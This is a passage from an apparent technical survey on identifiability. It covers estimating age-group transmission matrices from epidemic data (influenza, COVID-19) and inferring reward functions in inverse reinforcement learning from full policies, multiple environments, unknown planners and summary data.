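An estimate with an error of 0.6 when the true value is 1 would be little help in choosing whom to target. Yaari and colleagues suggest that the errors grow down the table because the two groups' curves become more alike, and the matrices support this. The population has 2 adults per child. Under the matrix in the top row, early growth settles at about 2 adult cases for every 3 child cases, so susceptible children run out much faster than susceptible adults. Under the matrix in the bottom row, it settles at 3 adult cases for every 2 child cases, which is closer to the population ratio, so susceptible people in the two groups run out at more similar rates.

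Data from several outbreaks help because the mix of cases differs between them. If children make up about 30 per cent of cases throughout one season, the data mostly determine 3a + 7b. A season in which they make up half adds information about a + b. The method assumes that K keeps the same pattern every year and that each season's virus multiplies every entry by the same factor. With two age groups, eleven seasons then require 14 numbers for the matrices instead of 44.

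Yaari and colleagues applied this to eleven influenza seasons in Israel between 1998 and 2013, using diagnoses of influenza-like illness from a health organisation that covers 20 to 25 per cent of the population. For the 1998 season, they estimated that in a fully susceptible population a case under 20 would infect 2.05 others under 20 and 0.30 adults, while an adult case would infect 1.85 adults and 0.11 people under 20. The 95 per cent intervals were narrow, for example 1.97 to 2.13 for the estimate of 2.05. In most seasons, the effective reproduction number among adults was below or just above 1, and they conclude that without children seasonal influenza would not spread in at least some years.

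The intervals are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Yaari and colleagues converted diagnoses into infections using reporting rates for each age group from an earlier model of the 2009 pandemic. They warn that unrecognised differences in reporting between age groups would bias the matrix. They also excluded three seasons that their model did not describe well, including the pandemic.

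The need for different curves limits how many age groups the data can support. Yaari, Huppert and Dattner (2019), in *A statistical methodology for data-driven partitioning of infectious disease incidence into age-groups*, start with all ages together and split them only where a test rejects proportional curves. In 14 Israeli influenza seasons, with ages sorted into 33 two-year bands, they found only two to four groups per season. Every season had a division between children and adults somewhere between ages 12 and 20. Four groups give a matrix with 16 entries, compared with 289 in the German contact survey. The test does not prove that the ages within a group transmit alike, since noise can hide a real difference.

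Ignoring age altogether is also a problem, because a model without age groups typically gave a lower R0 when fitted to the same seasons. This is consistent with the result that early totals preserve R0, since the fits covered whole seasons. One likely reason for the lower R0 is that the groups at highest risk run out of susceptible people first, which slows the epidemic. A model without age groups can reproduce that slowing only with lower transmission.

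### Contact surveys as a substitute

A regression over a whole outbreak comes too late for decisions about a new disease. Modellers therefore often take the pattern of K from a survey of social contacts and estimate only its overall level. The best-known survey is POLYMOD, published in 2008, which covered eight European countries. If C is the table of contacts, arranged with the infected group in the row, the model is

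K = qC,

where q is a single unknown factor. If the generation time is known, the early growth of the pooled counts fixes R0, and dividing R0 by the largest eigenvalue of C gives q. The cost is that the age pattern comes entirely from the survey and the assumption that contacts of all ages carry the same risk.

Suppose 30 per cent of a population are children, each child meets 7 children and 7 adults a day, and each adult meets 3 children and 7 adults. If early growth gives an R0 of 1.8, the model predicts that halving transmission from children would reduce the reproduction number to 1.39. If children are half as susceptible as adults, the same contacts and R0 require a larger q, and halving transmission from children reduces the reproduction number only to 1.58. If children are also half as infectious, it falls only to 1.70. All three versions fit the early totals equally well.

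Modellers can adjust for such differences by multiplying each entry of C by a susceptibility and an infectivity, as *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic* does, but these factors have to come from other data. *Estimating the impact of reopening schools on the reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* lists candidate values from 0.31 to 0.64 for the susceptibility of school-age children relative to adults. The value modellers choose can change their policy advice. For the San Francisco Bay Area, *School closures reduced social mixing of children during COVID-19* found that the estimated effect of closing schools in spring 2020 depended strongly on children's relative susceptibility. If people under 20 were half as susceptible as adults, closing schools was less effective than closing workplaces or limiting social gatherings.

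The contact data are also uncertain. Yaari and colleagues point out that people may misreport their contacts, that habits differ between countries, and that the relevant kind of contact depends on how a disease spreads. In the German survey that Suer and colleagues use, some parents answered for their children. Participants gave the ages of people they met in groups only as under 18, 18 to 64, or 65 and over, so the main analysis omits group contacts. That may matter most for schools, where many contacts happen in groups. Suer and colleagues also built a contact table from a simulated German population that mixes at random within households, schools, workplaces and municipalities. This table and the one from the survey led to noticeably different reproduction numbers and different patterns of spread between ages.

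### Products that counts cannot separate

Even a perfect estimate of K would not show why one age group infects another as much as it does. *Estimating age-stratified transmission and reproduction numbers during the early exponential phase* treats transmission between two age groups as the product of their contact rate, the susceptibility of one and the infectivity of the other. Case counts depend only on this product, so twice as many contacts at half the risk per contact would produce the same epidemic. *Estimation of age-stratified contact rates during the COVID-19 pandemic* had this problem even though it used virus tests and blood surveys as well as case reports. It estimated age differences in susceptibility in one analysis and in contacts in another, and the two models performed similarly.

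The distinction matters for policy because closing schools changes contacts, while a vaccine changes susceptibility. Separating contacts from susceptibility requires a different kind of data. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* suggests contact tracing or household studies for the similar problem of separating the transmission rates of its three clinical classes.

Under-reporting and prior immunity produce another ambiguity. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, study an SIR model without age groups in which health authorities record a fixed fraction p of infections and a fraction π of the population is immune at the start. They treat the recovery rate as known and prove that a perfect record of reported cases determines only

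β/p and β(1 − π).

With time measured in infectious periods, β equals R0. An epidemic with an R0 of 1.9, 30 per cent prior immunity and 40 per cent reporting therefore has exactly the same reported curve as one with an R0 of 1.33, no immunity and 28 per cent reporting. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24 per cent for the second epidemic, which do not satisfy its own conditions.) In both, health authorities would record 28 per cent of the population as cases if every susceptible person caught the infection. Each reported case therefore corresponds to the same proportion of the initially susceptible people being infected, so depletion cannot be used to tell the two epidemics apart.

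A survey can resolve this. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a population of 10,000 with a true R0 of 1.9 and sampled 1,000 people in each. Measuring immunity at the start gave R0 estimates with a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Measuring the share of infections that were reported, at the peak, gave a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The peak survey is less precise because fewer people are infectious at the peak than were immune at the start.

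The same argument works separately for each age group. In one scenario, all children are susceptible at the start and health authorities record one in five of their infections. In another, half of the children are immune at the start, authorities record two in five of their infections, and each child case would infect twice as many people of every age in a fully susceptible population. The second scenario has half as many child infections, but each is twice as infectious, so everyone faces the same exposure as in the first. Because authorities also record twice the share of child infections, the reported curves are identical in every age group throughout the outbreak.

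So even perfect counts by age cannot determine the infectivity of any group whose reporting fraction and prior immunity are both unknown. Assuming that everyone was susceptible at the start removes this ambiguity, but may give the wrong infectivities.

### Why there were few child cases of COVID-19

In early 2020, children made up a small share of reported COVID-19 cases. They might have been less susceptible than adults, or they might have been infected as often but had milder symptoms, so fewer were tested. Reported cases alone could fit either explanation. Early in an outbreak, halving a group's susceptibility also has the same effect on case numbers as making half of it immune, but hardly anyone was immune to the new virus.

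*Unreported Cases for Age Dependent COVID-19 Outbreak in Japan* plots reported infections per 10,000 people in each age class and describes the bars as showing susceptibility. That reading is correct only if exposure and reporting are equal at all ages.

In the preprint of *Age-dependent effects in the transmission and control of COVID-19 epidemics* (2020), Davies, Klepac and colleagues fitted rival models to the early epidemic in Wuhan, including one in which susceptibility varied with age and another in which the share of infections that cause symptoms varied with age. Their final estimates, from six countries, combine the two explanations. They estimated that people under 20 were about half as susceptible as older adults, and that the share of infections with symptoms rose from 21 per cent at ages 10 to 19 to 69 per cent above 70. Case counts alone were not enough to establish this, and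 they also examined how their estimates changed with the additional data they used.

Omori, Matsuyama and Nakata (2020), in *The age distribution of mortality from novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, looked at deaths instead. If older people died more often only because they were more susceptible to infection, deaths should be spread more evenly across ages where R0 is higher, because the infection reaches more of the less susceptible young. But the age distributions of deaths in Italy, Spain and Japan were similar, even though published estimates of R0 ranged from 1.7 in Japan to as much as 3.3 in Italy. They conclude that differences in severity explain much of the pattern, but they could not tell whether the remaining age effect in Italy and Spain came from susceptibility or from the share of infections with symptoms.

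Household data provide more direct evidence. In *The role of children in the spread of COVID-19*, Dattner, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied 637 households in the Israeli city of Bnei Brak in which every member had a swab test. Not counting the first case in each household, 25 per cent of people under 20 and 44 per cent of adults tested positive. The team also tested the blood of 705 household members for antibodies, which show past infection. The swabs had detected 48 per cent of the children with antibodies and 80 per cent of the adults with them. After correcting for missed infections and including first cases, the researchers estimated that 45 per cent of children and 71 per cent of adults had been infected. Children therefore tested positive less often partly because swabs missed more of their infections and partly because a smaller share of them were infected.

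Dattner and colleagues estimated susceptibility and infectivity using only the numbers of infected children and adults in each household. These counts are close to a final size by age, which could not identify infectivity in a single large outbreak. But the households provided hundreds of small outbreaks, with different numbers of children and adults and different first cases, so the exposure came from different mixes of people. Children were estimated to be 43 per cent as susceptible as adults (95 per cent interval 31 to 55 per cent) and 63 per cent as infectious, with a much wider interval of 37 to 88 per cent. Most outbreaks had started with an adult, and Dattner and colleagues say more households with a child as the first case would have helped.

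These estimates apply to transmission at home. Dattner and colleagues note that closer and more frequent contact among children at school could offset their lower susceptibility, so an official deciding about schools would still need to know how much contact happens there.

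## What complete behaviour reveals about a reward function

We cannot learn more from a score than from the agent's complete policy, so we start with policies. We first assume that the observer knows the whole policy, the behavioural model that produced it, the transition probabilities and the discount rate γ (γ was the recovery rate in the epidemic models). Even this observer cannot determine the reward function from one environment.

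### Three changes that can leave behaviour the same

Potential shaping starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a then becomes

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Along a whole path these gains and losses cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), the loss from leaving the starting state. So all paths from the same start change in value by the same amount, and the agent's best choices stay the same.

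Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 chooses between two doors. Going through the left door gives a reward of 2 and going through the right door gives 1, with no rewards afterwards. If the room behind the left door is given a potential of −2.5 and every other state a potential of 0, the reward for going through the left door becomes 2 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0, but leaving the room behind it gives 2.5, which is worth 2 at the start. A Boltzmann-rational agent with c = 1 goes left 73 per cent of the time under either reward function, so an observer can't tell whether it values going through the left door or leaving the room behind it.

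Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like switching from pounds to pence. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states, S′, while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove which of these changes an observer could detect under three behavioural models. One of them, the maximum-entropy model, is new here. Its agent maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Its policy resembles a Boltzmann-rational one with c = 1/λ, except that this agent takes into account its own randomness in later steps.

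| Policy | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Positive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, c known | undetectable | undetectable | detectable |
| maximum-entropy, λ known | undetectable | undetectable | detectable |
| optimal | undetectable | undetectable | undetectable |

Scaling is detectable in the first two rows because how often an agent makes mistakes depends on how much its options differ. In the two-corridor example with c = 1, multiplying the rewards by 10 would raise the share of better choices from 73 per cent to almost 100 per cent. An optimal agent takes the better corridor at either scale, so its behaviour reveals less. An observer who doesn't know c can't determine the scale, because multiplying all rewards by 10 and dividing c by 10 gives the same behaviour.

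For the two noisy models, potential shaping and S′-redistribution account for all the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. An optimal policy leaves more ambiguity, because any reward function with the same best actions fits it, and in all but the simplest environments these reward functions can rank the other policies differently.

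### Every reward function that fits

For maximum-entropy agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the whole indistinguishable set. They let the reward r(s, a) depend only on the state and the action. Write v(s) for the value of state s to the agent, π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a there, and P(s′|s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. A maximum-entropy policy satisfies

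λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of v gives a reward function that produces the observed policy, and that no other reward functions do. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n remain free. In a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, a complete policy therefore leaves 100 of the 400 rewards undetermined.

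One permitted choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, because every state has the same value. So in a single environment, the behaviour of an agent that works towards a distant goal could also come from an agent that cares only about its next action. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume the second kind of agent.

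### What happens when the environment changes

A researcher usually wants the reward function to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, where the ambiguity can matter. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal chance, while the alternative gives a certain reward of 0.5. The action is worth 1 whether the rewards for the two outcomes are (1, 1) or (2, 0), so the agent behaves identically under these two reward functions, which differ by S′-redistribution. Now suppose outcome 2 becomes 90 per cent likely. The action is still worth 1 under the first reward function but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under the second, so an optimal agent would take the action under the first and the alternative under the second. A Boltzmann-rational agent with c = 1 would have taken the action 62 per cent of the time before the change. It would still do so 62 per cent of the time under the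 first reward function, but only 43 per cent under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, even slightly, S′-redistribution can give actions any expected reward in the new environment without affecting behaviour in the old one. For example, if the probability of outcome 2 rises from 50 to 51 per cent, rewards of −449 and 451 still average 1 under the old odds but make the action worth 10 under the new ones. Skalse and Abate measure this disagreement with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, for those that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, some pairs of reward functions that fitted the old behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1.

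Rewards of −449 and 451 may be implausible, and limiting the size of the rewards lets the observer predict some choices. If the observer knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, the action is worth between 0.98 and 1.02 when outcome 2 is 51 per cent likely, so it beats the alternative under every reward function that fits. When outcome 2 is 90 per cent likely, the action is worth between 0.2 and 1.8, and the observer can't predict the choice.

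Potential shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under any transitions, because the gains and losses cancel along every path, however likely the path is. But this holds only if the discount rate also stays the same. In the two-door example, suppose the agent is more impatient, with a γ of 0.2. If the left door itself gives a reward of 2, the agent should still go left. If leaving the room behind it gives 2.5 instead, going left is now worth only 0.5, and the agent should take the 1 on the right. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount rate can cause this kind of disagreement, provided that actions affect the transitions at all.

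### Watching the same agent in several environments

If two reward functions imply different behaviour in a new environment, an observer could tell them apart by watching the agent there. In the two-outcome example, suppose the agent's choices show that the action is worth 1 at even odds and 0.2 when outcome 2 is 90 per cent likely. If the outcomes have rewards x and y, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.2, so x = 2 and y = 0. Data from several influenza seasons helped to recover the transmission matrix in the same way.

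Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can design the environments for an optimal agent whose reward is assumed to depend only on the state. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. For the next round, the experimenter raises α if the agent took the gamble and lowers it if the agent stayed. Ten rounds locate each state's reward to within a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. For 100 states, about 24 environments would be enough,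 with seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and ten for the gambles.

An agent's complete behaviour reveals its reward function up to positive scaling and an added constant, neither of which could affect an optimal agent's choices in any environment. The one exception is an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. It has no reason to prefer any action, so it might behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, and no experiment can rule this out.

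Few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to square x may like only x, or may also like square y a little and pass through it on the way. The experimenter can place walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent settles at y and its discount rate is 0.8, y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x, since 0.8⁷ = 0.21. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, even the best single maze they tried left an error of more than 5 in some square's reward.

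### The rank condition

An observer who cannot choose the environments needs a way to check whether the available ones are enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from the formula of Cao and colleagues. Suppose the observer has seen maximum-entropy policies π₁ and π₂ for the same reward function in two environments, with transition probabilities P₁ and P₂ and discount rates γ₁ and γ₂. The formula must give the same r(s, a) in both, so for every state and action

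v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

The observer knows the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values v₁ and v₂ of each state. The equations cannot determine all 2n unknowns, because adding a constant to every reward shifts the values without changing behaviour. At most 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

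To count them, write P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ for the n-by-n tables of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ   I − γ₂P₂ₐ ]

for all the actions. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of independent equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward function up to an added constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. If the second environment is a copy of the first, the rank is only n, and n numbers stay free, as they were with a single environment. Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but one that is harder to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains it in terms of shaping: the reward function is not identifiable if some non-trivial shaping fits the behaviour in both environments.

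The environments need not differ much. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues made the agent slip to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time in one version and 20 per cent in the other, and the condition held. It also held, with a rank of 35, in all 100 of their trials with randomly generated transitions between 18 states.

Two discount rates can be enough even if the transitions are the same. The condition then requires the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, to have rank n − 1. It holds for two rooms with the actions "stay" and "switch". If both actions had the same effect, the differences would all be zero and the second discount rate would add no information. In the example of the two doors, a Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.2 would go left 73 per cent of the time if the left door gives a reward of 2, but only 38 per cent of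 the time if that reward comes one step later. The difficulty in practice is finding two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates.

These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. The formula then averages v over the next states, and this average changes with the transitions, which is why a second environment can help. If the reward may also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under all transitions, so adding environments with the same discount rate cannot remove that ambiguity. The observer then needs a second discount rate as well as different transitions.

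### When more environments do not help

An agent may be unable to influence some parts of the state, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable evolves independently of everything else in the state, the reward function can't be identified from any number of environments. An agent that enjoys windy days makes the same choices as one that doesn't, since neither can affect the wind.

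Prediction can still be possible despite this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when every reward function that fits the observed environments also produces the right policy in a new one. This condition holds exactly when watching the agent in the new environment would not narrow the reward function any further. In a simulated grid with wind, four environments with different wind patterns did not identify the reward function, and adding more gave no further information. But a reward function inferred from these four still produced the right policy under a new wind pattern.

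Knowing the form of the reward function can remove the ambiguity altogether. In a standard model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and two levels of economic uncertainty, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. This assumption was enough to identify the reward exactly, rather than only up to an added constant.

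Observers must estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix that fails the condition appear to meet it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin in terms of the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which is close to zero when the equations are nearly dependent. With four actions and discount rates of at most 0.9, this value must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the transition tables. Cao and colleagues also note that nearly dependent equations greatly magnify errors in the estimated policies. The regression for age groups had the same weakness when the case curves of children and adults were nearly proportional.

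### Deadlines, structure and finite data

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts, and with two steps left the agent also considers the next one, so an observer can separate present from future rewards by watching how the agent's behaviour changes. In the doors example, an agent with one step left would go left 73 per cent of the time if the door itself pays 2, and 27 per cent of the time if the payment comes a step too late to collect. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's behaviour before a deadline can identify a reward function up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, the observer must know any final reward, and the agent must be able to reach every state. The agent's possible sequences of actions must also be varied enough to satisfy another rank condition.

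If the reward may change at every step, this advantage disappears, much as daily changes in the transmission rate removed the information in an epidemic's later course. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the possibilities by looking for the reward function that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeping the reward constant for as long as the behaviour allows, and they prove that this minimises the number of changes. They also propose a method that looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. Both methods rely on the true reward being simple in the chosen sense, which the behaviour cannot confirm.

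Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. For maximum-entropy agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, they also prove that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. When the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic, no method can do much better.

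Their measure of error gives more importance to changes in the weights that affect how well the model fits the behaviour. It ignores errors in any combination of weights that has no effect on behaviour. Even with the guarantee, more demonstrations improve only the estimate of what is identifiable. They leave the rest as uncertain as before, so they may never reveal every weight.

### When the way the agent decides is unknown

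All these results assume that the observer knows the right behavioural model, but an observer of people may have to infer it too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that if the planner is unknown, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

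This would matter to anyone building a machine to help people get what they want. The machine's regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, because some absurd explanations are very simple. For example, the person may want nothing and act as they do regardless. Or they may earn a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward. A program for either explanation needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour. Any correct explanation must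 also generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of the same behaviour, about as long as the original. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the move that serves this aim worst. Watching more games or changing the rules would not distinguish the two players, because the reversals cancel in every environment.

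The argument about simplicity has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language in which a few basic operations are short. They prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, but argue only informally that the true one is more complex. For instance, they point out that a full account of a person's biases would have to say how strong each bias is in each situation. But even if the true explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, its reversal would be too, so choosing the simplest explanation would still not pick out the true one.

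Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions. Even a weak one can rule out many explanations. If we assume that chess players do better by their own standards than they would by moving at random, we can rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose. People often agree about what others want, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. Another approach is to learn the planner separately, for instance from tasks whose goal the observer already knows, and then assume that the person decides in the same way elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in two steps in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties.

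Even exact knowledge of the planner may not be enough if the observer wants to use a different one. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate study agents that discount hyperbolically, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount rate. In their example, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumed optimal choices and a constant discount rate would wrongly conclude that the person didn't mind paying for a membership they never used.

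An observer who knows about the hyperbolic discounting avoids this mistake, but still can't tell what would be best for the person under a constant discount rate. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that is certain to end, and for nearly every constant rate, some other reward function produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at that rate. An adviser who wanted to recommend a plan the person would not later regret therefore couldn't rely on their behaviour alone, and might have to ask how much they value being fit.

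## Inferring rewards from summaries of behaviour

An observer rarely has an agent's complete policy, and may not even have a record of its individual actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who chooses her route to work partly for its scenery. Someone who knows only how long her journeys take wants to infer what scenery she likes. Observers often have only limited data like this because sensors miss parts of a path, detailed records are expensive to collect and store, and organisations release summaries to protect privacy.

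### Adding up every path that fits

A path is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as one journey to work. For a candidate set of reward parameters θ, the probability of observing a summary y is

P(y|θ) = Σ P(y|path) P(path|θ),

where the sum runs over all possible paths. The summary function gives the first factor, which is simply 1 or 0 if each path always produces the same summary. To get the second, the observer multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probabilities of all the agent's actions and of the transitions that follow them. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the agent follows an optimal policy for θ. With several independent episodes, their probabilities multiply, and the result, seen as a function of θ, is the likelihood.

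Suppose Alice can go through a park or through a town, which both take 30 minutes, or along the coast, which takes 40. If she prefers parks, she might go through the park on 60 per cent of days, the town on 10 per cent and along the coast on 30 per cent. If she prefers towns, the park and town percentages might be swapped. Either way, her journey takes 30 minutes on 70 per cent of days, so no number of journey times would show whether she prefers parks or towns.

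The exact sum has too many terms to compute as the sequences get longer. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million sequences of 12 moves, and each additional move quadruples that number. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore propose two approximations.

The first is a Monte Carlo estimate. For each candidate θ, the observer computes an optimal policy, uses it to simulate, say, 1,000 paths, and averages P(y|path) over them. If the summary is a journey time, this average is the share of simulated journeys that take exactly the observed time. When the observed time is rare, the simulated journeys may all miss it, which would make the estimate zero. To avoid this, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski add a small constant, one divided by the number of simulated paths.

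The second, approximate Bayesian computation, needs only approximate matches. The observer summarises the simulated paths and measures how far these summaries are from the real data, for example by comparing average journey times. The score of θ is the probability that this discrepancy is within a threshold. A threshold of zero can give the exact likelihood, but hardly any simulation would meet it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set the threshold at the smallest discrepancy they expect the model to reach, so the method ranks the candidates even if none fits well.

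Both approximations require computing a new optimal policy for every candidate θ, which is slow. To limit the number of candidates, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a smooth surface to the results so far and use it to choose which θ to try next. They tried 200 candidates for two unknown weights and 600 for three.

### Preferences from the length of a journey

They first tested the methods on a simulated agent that walks from a random square at the edge of a grid to the centre. Squares can have features, such as swamp or forest, and each feature has a negative weight in the agent's reward function. Every step also reduces the reward by 0.05. The observer knows the map but sees only where each journey starts and how many steps it takes.

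On grids 9 and 11 squares wide, both approximations recovered the weights about as accurately as the exact method, with no statistically significant difference over 30 repetitions. This comparison left out journeys of more than 12 steps (3 and 7 per cent of the total) to keep the exact method feasible. The approximations also recovered the weights on larger grids, where the exact method was too slow to use.

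In one example with two features, the journeys determined the ratio of the weights well but left their scale uncertain. This is probably because the true weights, −0.33 and −0.67, were already large compared with the penalty for each step, so doubling both would have changed few routes. In another example the journeys determined both weights accurately, and in a third they determined neither. The single best estimate alone would not show these differences, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recommend estimating the whole likelihood.

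An observer can infer from the number of steps an agent takes that it dislikes swamps. Suppose the direct route from one starting square takes 10 steps and crosses two squares of swamp, while a dry route takes 14. If the agent arrives after 14 steps, and we ignore discounting and accidental moves, the penalty for two squares of swamp must be at least as large as the penalty for four extra steps. The penalty for each square of swamp is therefore at least that of two steps, or 0.10. From another starting square, the agent may have to choose between a detour and a forest, and from a third between forest and swamp. With a single starting square, the observer would see the same choice repeatedly.

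The observer needs the map for this reasoning, because without it 14 steps could be the length of the shortest route. The observer must also know what the summary records, since a journey time that includes a stop for coffee would suggest a detour that never happened. There were only two or three unknown weights to infer, and the observer would need many more comparisons if each of the 81 squares in the smallest grid had its own weight.

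Kangasrääsiö and Kaski say that inference is possible for any summary function that the observer can evaluate. This is true in that the observer can always compute or approximate a likelihood, but it may be flat, as it is for Alice's parks and towns. They acknowledge that some summaries contain too little information, and that observers have to check for this in each application.

### Right times, wrong eye movements

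The second experiment used data from people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. In the model, a user looks at one item after another and loses reward for every millisecond this takes. The user earns a reward for clicking the target, or for giving up when the menu does not contain it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski estimated three parameters: the length of each look, the time needed to click, and the probability of remembering the menu's layout. They used only the completion times and whether the target was in the menu. The table compares averages from the best-fitting model with those from the real users.

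| | model | people |
|---|---|---|
| completion time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| completion time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| eye movements, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| eye movements, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The simulated completion times match the real ones well, but the numbers of eye movements differ. When the target was present, simulated users made about 40 per cent more eye movements than real ones, and when it was absent they made about a quarter fewer. Completion times alone could not have revealed this, because three looks of 260 ms take as long as two of 390 ms. Similarly, the best fit had looks of 260 ms, but somewhat longer looks also fitted if users remembered the menu more often.

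Kangasrääsiö and Kaski conclude that the model reproduces the general features of the data. This is true for someone who wants to predict completion times, but a designer who used the model to work out how many items people look at before clicking would get the wrong answer.

### A single snapshot

The state of a room after someone has been living in it also summarises their behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) infers preferences from one such state by summing over the pasts that could have led to it. If Alice has been walking around a room and the vase in the middle is still intact, she probably took care to avoid it, and a robot that works there should do the same.

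In another of their examples, a toy train runs on batteries. The room used to have two spare batteries, but now it has one, and the train is still running. Alice may want the train to run, or she may dislike having batteries around. The two preferences explain the state of the room almost equally well, and the algorithm inferred both. The robot still did what Alice wanted by putting the last battery in the train, which serves either preference. The ambiguity could have mattered if the robot had been able to throw the battery away.

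The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Shah and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the transition probabilities and that its designers have listed the relevant features. Even with these assumptions, summing over possible pasts can take a lot of computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which infers a person's goal from a snapshot, notes that an earlier method needed over 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal.

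### Averages of features

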